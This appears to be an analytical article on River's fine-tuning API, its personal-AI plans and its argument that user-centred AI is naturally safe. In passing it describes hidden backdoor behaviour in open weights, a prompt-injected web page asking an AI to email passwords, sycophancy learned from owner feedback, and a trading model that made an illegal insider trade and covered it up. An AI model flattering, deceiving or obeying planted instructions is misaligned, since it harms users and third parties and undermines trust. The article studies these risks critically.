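If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. Their product is the same size as W, so LoRA can change every weight in W, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. LoRA is often enough to change how a model does a task, but it is less suited to teaching the model many new facts.

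After each update, River needs to send only the add-on to the machines that generate answers. For this matrix, that means sending 128 times fewer numbers. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that LoRA lets customers sample from a model while they are updating it, "with very low overhead". One copy of the original model can also serve many customers, each with a different add-on.

The Next Web reported that a complex reinforcement learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes through River's API. But Babuschkin said in the interview that, with the help of a coding agent, "we can implement" such a run in that time. A training run can take much longer to finish than to write and launch. River also advertises two- to fourfold savings over closed-source alternatives, which The Next Web does not name.

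### The planned route to personal AI

The API is River's first product, and Babuschkin says it is "not yet useful for every individual" because it requires a lot of data and the ability to code. River is still planning or developing tools for consumers, models that it would train from scratch and release with open weights, and hardware meant to keep a personal AI close to its owner. Personal AI is River's term for an AI that its user owns, controls and shapes by training.

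In Babuschkin's example, a user tells the AI to be more casual, "like we're friends", and the request starts a training process that changes the model's weights. He says this is not really possible today. Current chatbots mostly handle such requests by saving a note and adding it to later prompts. In *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay proposing AIs that imitate a single owner's values, Gwern complains that an hour spent correcting a model with fixed weights is "an hour down the drain".

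River needs continual learning, in which a model learns from new experience after release without losing what it learned before. Babuschkin named two methods his team is exploring. Online reinforcement learning keeps training the model on its interactions with users, and on-policy self-distillation turns an instruction into a change in the model's weights.

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the instruction to be casual. The student writes a reply, and at each word the training software compares the probabilities that the two assign to what could come next. If the teacher gives "Hey" a 70% chance of opening the reply and the student gives it 5%, training moves the student's figure towards 70%. "On-policy" means that the student writes the practice text itself, so training corrects the mistakes it makes. After enough rounds, the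 student answers without the instruction roughly as it would have answered with it.

The method can only teach behaviour that the model already manages when asked. The new behaviour can also spread to tasks where the user doesn't want it. A user who wants friendlier chat may not want a friendlier letter to the tax office, and a short request does not specify where the change should apply. With LoRA, the owner can discard a bad add-on and go back to the original model.

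Gwern is more optimistic than Babuschkin about forgetting, and considers it largely solved by using larger models and mixing a little old data into the new. Gwern thinks the harder problem is that models use facts learned in fine-tuning less well than the same facts placed in a prompt. Gwern also estimates that learning continuously costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and advises anyone designing such a system in 2026 to plan for over $1,000 a month per user. Babuschkin wants AI to be "open, freely available, and affordable". Prices for a given level of performance are falling quickly, so Gwern's estimate for 2026 may not rule that out in later years.

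### The case for open models

Babuschkin argues mainly against concentrated power. He told General Catalyst that no single large company should control everything or decide "what you're allowed to do". He had seen an example at xAI, where one line in a system prompt slanted Grok's answers about its owner for every user. He also warns companies that letting the big laboratories train on their data gives away much of what makes their business work.

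He also makes a moral argument. Models learn from what humanity has written, so he thinks the weights from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, should be given back to everyone for free. This is a good reason to share the benefits of AI widely, but a weaker reason to publish the weights. Cheap access or a tax on AI profits would also share the benefits, and the developer could still withdraw the model.

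The third argument is about China, whose labs have driven much of the recent progress in open models. Babuschkin worries that somebody could embed hidden behaviour in the weights, and that Chinese labs could stop releasing models that American companies have come to rely on. He wants the United States to produce better open models and hopes River will build them. As evidence that this is feasible, he says that "we" (apparently xAI) built a team, datasets, infrastructure and algorithms from scratch in about two years.

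His investors have their own reasons to agree. Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, called River's plans "a priority for American resilience". Nvidia signed an open letter in favour of American open-weight models that summer. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI did not sign, but TheZvi had reported about ten days earlier, in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed after the first group. TheZvi dismisses the letter as business strategy, because a company that sells chips gains when the models that run on them are cheap. Nvidia's interest makes its support weak evidence for the argument, though the argument may still be right.

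Babuschkin expects superintelligent systems to stay closed, with access limited to governments and large corporations. He expects everybody else to use open models, because few people would pay a high price when the weights are free. He thinks open models will account for most AI use within four to five years, though he stresses how uncertain that is. Gwern estimates that open models have historically trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months.

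This forecast is hard to reconcile with his argument about power. If it is right, open models would stop a few companies from controlling everyday AI, but the most powerful systems would still belong to those companies and to governments. A person with a loyal open model might have to deal with an insurer or a state that uses a far stronger one. Babuschkin also said that open models might one day surpass proprietary ones. That would ease this problem, but it would also make superintelligence available to anyone and greatly increase the danger of misuse.

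### Is safety "the natural result"?

In June 2026 Babuschkin argued that alignment and safety are "the natural result" of building AI around its user, rather than separate problems. He described an AI that "can be trusted to act in your interest". Ten months earlier he had called safety research critical and planned to fund it.

Part of this argument makes sense, because a chatbot company can train its model to serve the company's own interests, such as selling subscriptions or keeping people talking, even when that is bad for the user. An AI that the user owns and trains would not have that conflict of interest.

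But "built around its user" can mean two things. It can mean that the user has the right and the tools to decide what the AI should do, which is what River is trying to provide, or that the AI reliably does what the user decides. Under the second meaning, the AI is aligned with its user by definition, so saying it "can be trusted" assumes what Babuschkin has to show. Under the first, alignment doesn't follow. xAI owned Grok and controlled its weights, prompts and surrounding software, yet Grok praised Hitler in public and xAI had to apologise. Ownership settles whose goals the model should pursue, but the owner still has to get the model to pursue them. That is the technical problem of alignment, and it is just as hard for an owner with one laptop as for xAI, probably harder.

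River's own methods could cause problems. Babuschkin compares online reinforcement learning to a recommendation system, which picks the next video or post based on what people clicked on before. Clicks record what held someone's attention, which may be bad for them. A personal AI that trains on its owner's reactions could learn to flatter, since people tend to respond well to flattery. The owner would have trained it to do this without any company interfering.

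Gwern offers a better account of how a personal AI might earn trust. The AI should ask its owner whenever it is unsure, learn permanently from the answer, and take up as little of the owner's time as possible. Because the owner can always supply the right answer, each mistake should make the next one less likely. Gwern thinks this could let the AI handle more than 99% of its work alone, but says such systems "cannot solve larger AI alignment problems". Gwern has founded a start-up to build them, so this admission goes against Gwern's own interest and deserves some weight.

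Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so they keep any hidden behaviour of the kind that Babuschkin fears in Chinese models. The add-on may mask that behaviour, but the owner would have a hard time telling whether it had.

### What loyal AIs could protect, and whom they could harm

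The best reply on Babuschkin's behalf is that centralized AI is dangerous too. When one company controls the AI that a billion people use, a single bad decision affects all of them, and whoever controls the company gains enormous influence. If people controlled their own systems, many mistakes would stay small, and no single owner could quietly change everybody's answers. A laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities would not measure this safety benefit. The benefit is smaller if most personal AIs run on the same few open models, because they share those models' flaws.

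A loyal AI could also defend its owner. Gwern describes a great-aunt who got so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself with the telephone and had her daughter screen them. Gwern expects AI-generated fraud to put most people in her position within a few years, and wants a "guardian angel" to check every message for manipulation. An AI that knew its owner well might also be harder to hijack. If a web page contained instructions to email the owner's passwords to a stranger, the AI could recognise that the owner would never want this. Gwern presents that resistance as speculation. The summer 2026 prototype is an experiment on Gwern's own writings.

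None of this protects people who would be harmed by what the owner wants. If a fraudster's personal AI works as intended, it is loyal to the fraudster. AI safety includes preventing misuse, so in this case better alignment with the user makes the AI less safe. The AI may also do harm on its user's behalf without being told to. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an experiment in which a model trading shares took "a calculated risk" on an illegal insider trade. According to the essay, the model inferred that its user wanted it to make the trade and then cover it up. If that is right, the model was trying to serve its user, and the victims were other investors.

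River could deal with this by having its AIs refuse to harm others, whatever the owner says. That would be a reasonable rule, but it would come from River or the law rather than the user, so safety would no longer follow naturally from building around the user. Gwern takes the opposite view, writing that the owner's ethics are "not the GA-developer's problem". This is at least consistent, but it leaves victims to rely on the police or their own guardian angels.

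Honest users can come into conflict as well. A landlord's AI and a tenant's AI can each serve its owner perfectly and still fight over the lease, and the side with the stronger model will tend to win. If every job-seeker's AI sends a thousand applications, each AI is doing what its owner wants, but employers receive too many to read. People settle such conflicts with courts, contracts and shared rules. Personal AIs would need these too, and training each AI to follow its owner's wishes more closely would not produce them.

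TheZvi has a broader objection, to open weights in general. Users can strip the restrictions from an open model, and nobody can recall or switch off the copies, so he concludes that open models at the frontier of capability are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". He accepts that one can support open models up to some level of capability. He answers the argument about power by saying that once anyone can download a truly dangerous model, governments will watch everybody closely to prevent a disaster, leaving people less free than if the developer had kept it closed. How much surveillance would follow is a guess, but he is right that released models can't be recalled. This matters most for River's plan to release its own models. River's API works with models that are already public, but it makes reinforcement learning possible without what Babuschkin calls "a ton of expertise", and that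 also makes it easier for people with bad aims.

TheZvi does not mention River, and there is no known detailed criticism of the company by name. River has no known safety policy or public rules on what customers may train, though some rules may well exist, since companies that sell an API normally have terms of use. Such rules would matter more at River than Babuschkin's claim suggests, because River can turn a customer away or stop a run as long as customers train on its machines. It loses that control over a customer who has taken a finished model elsewhere.
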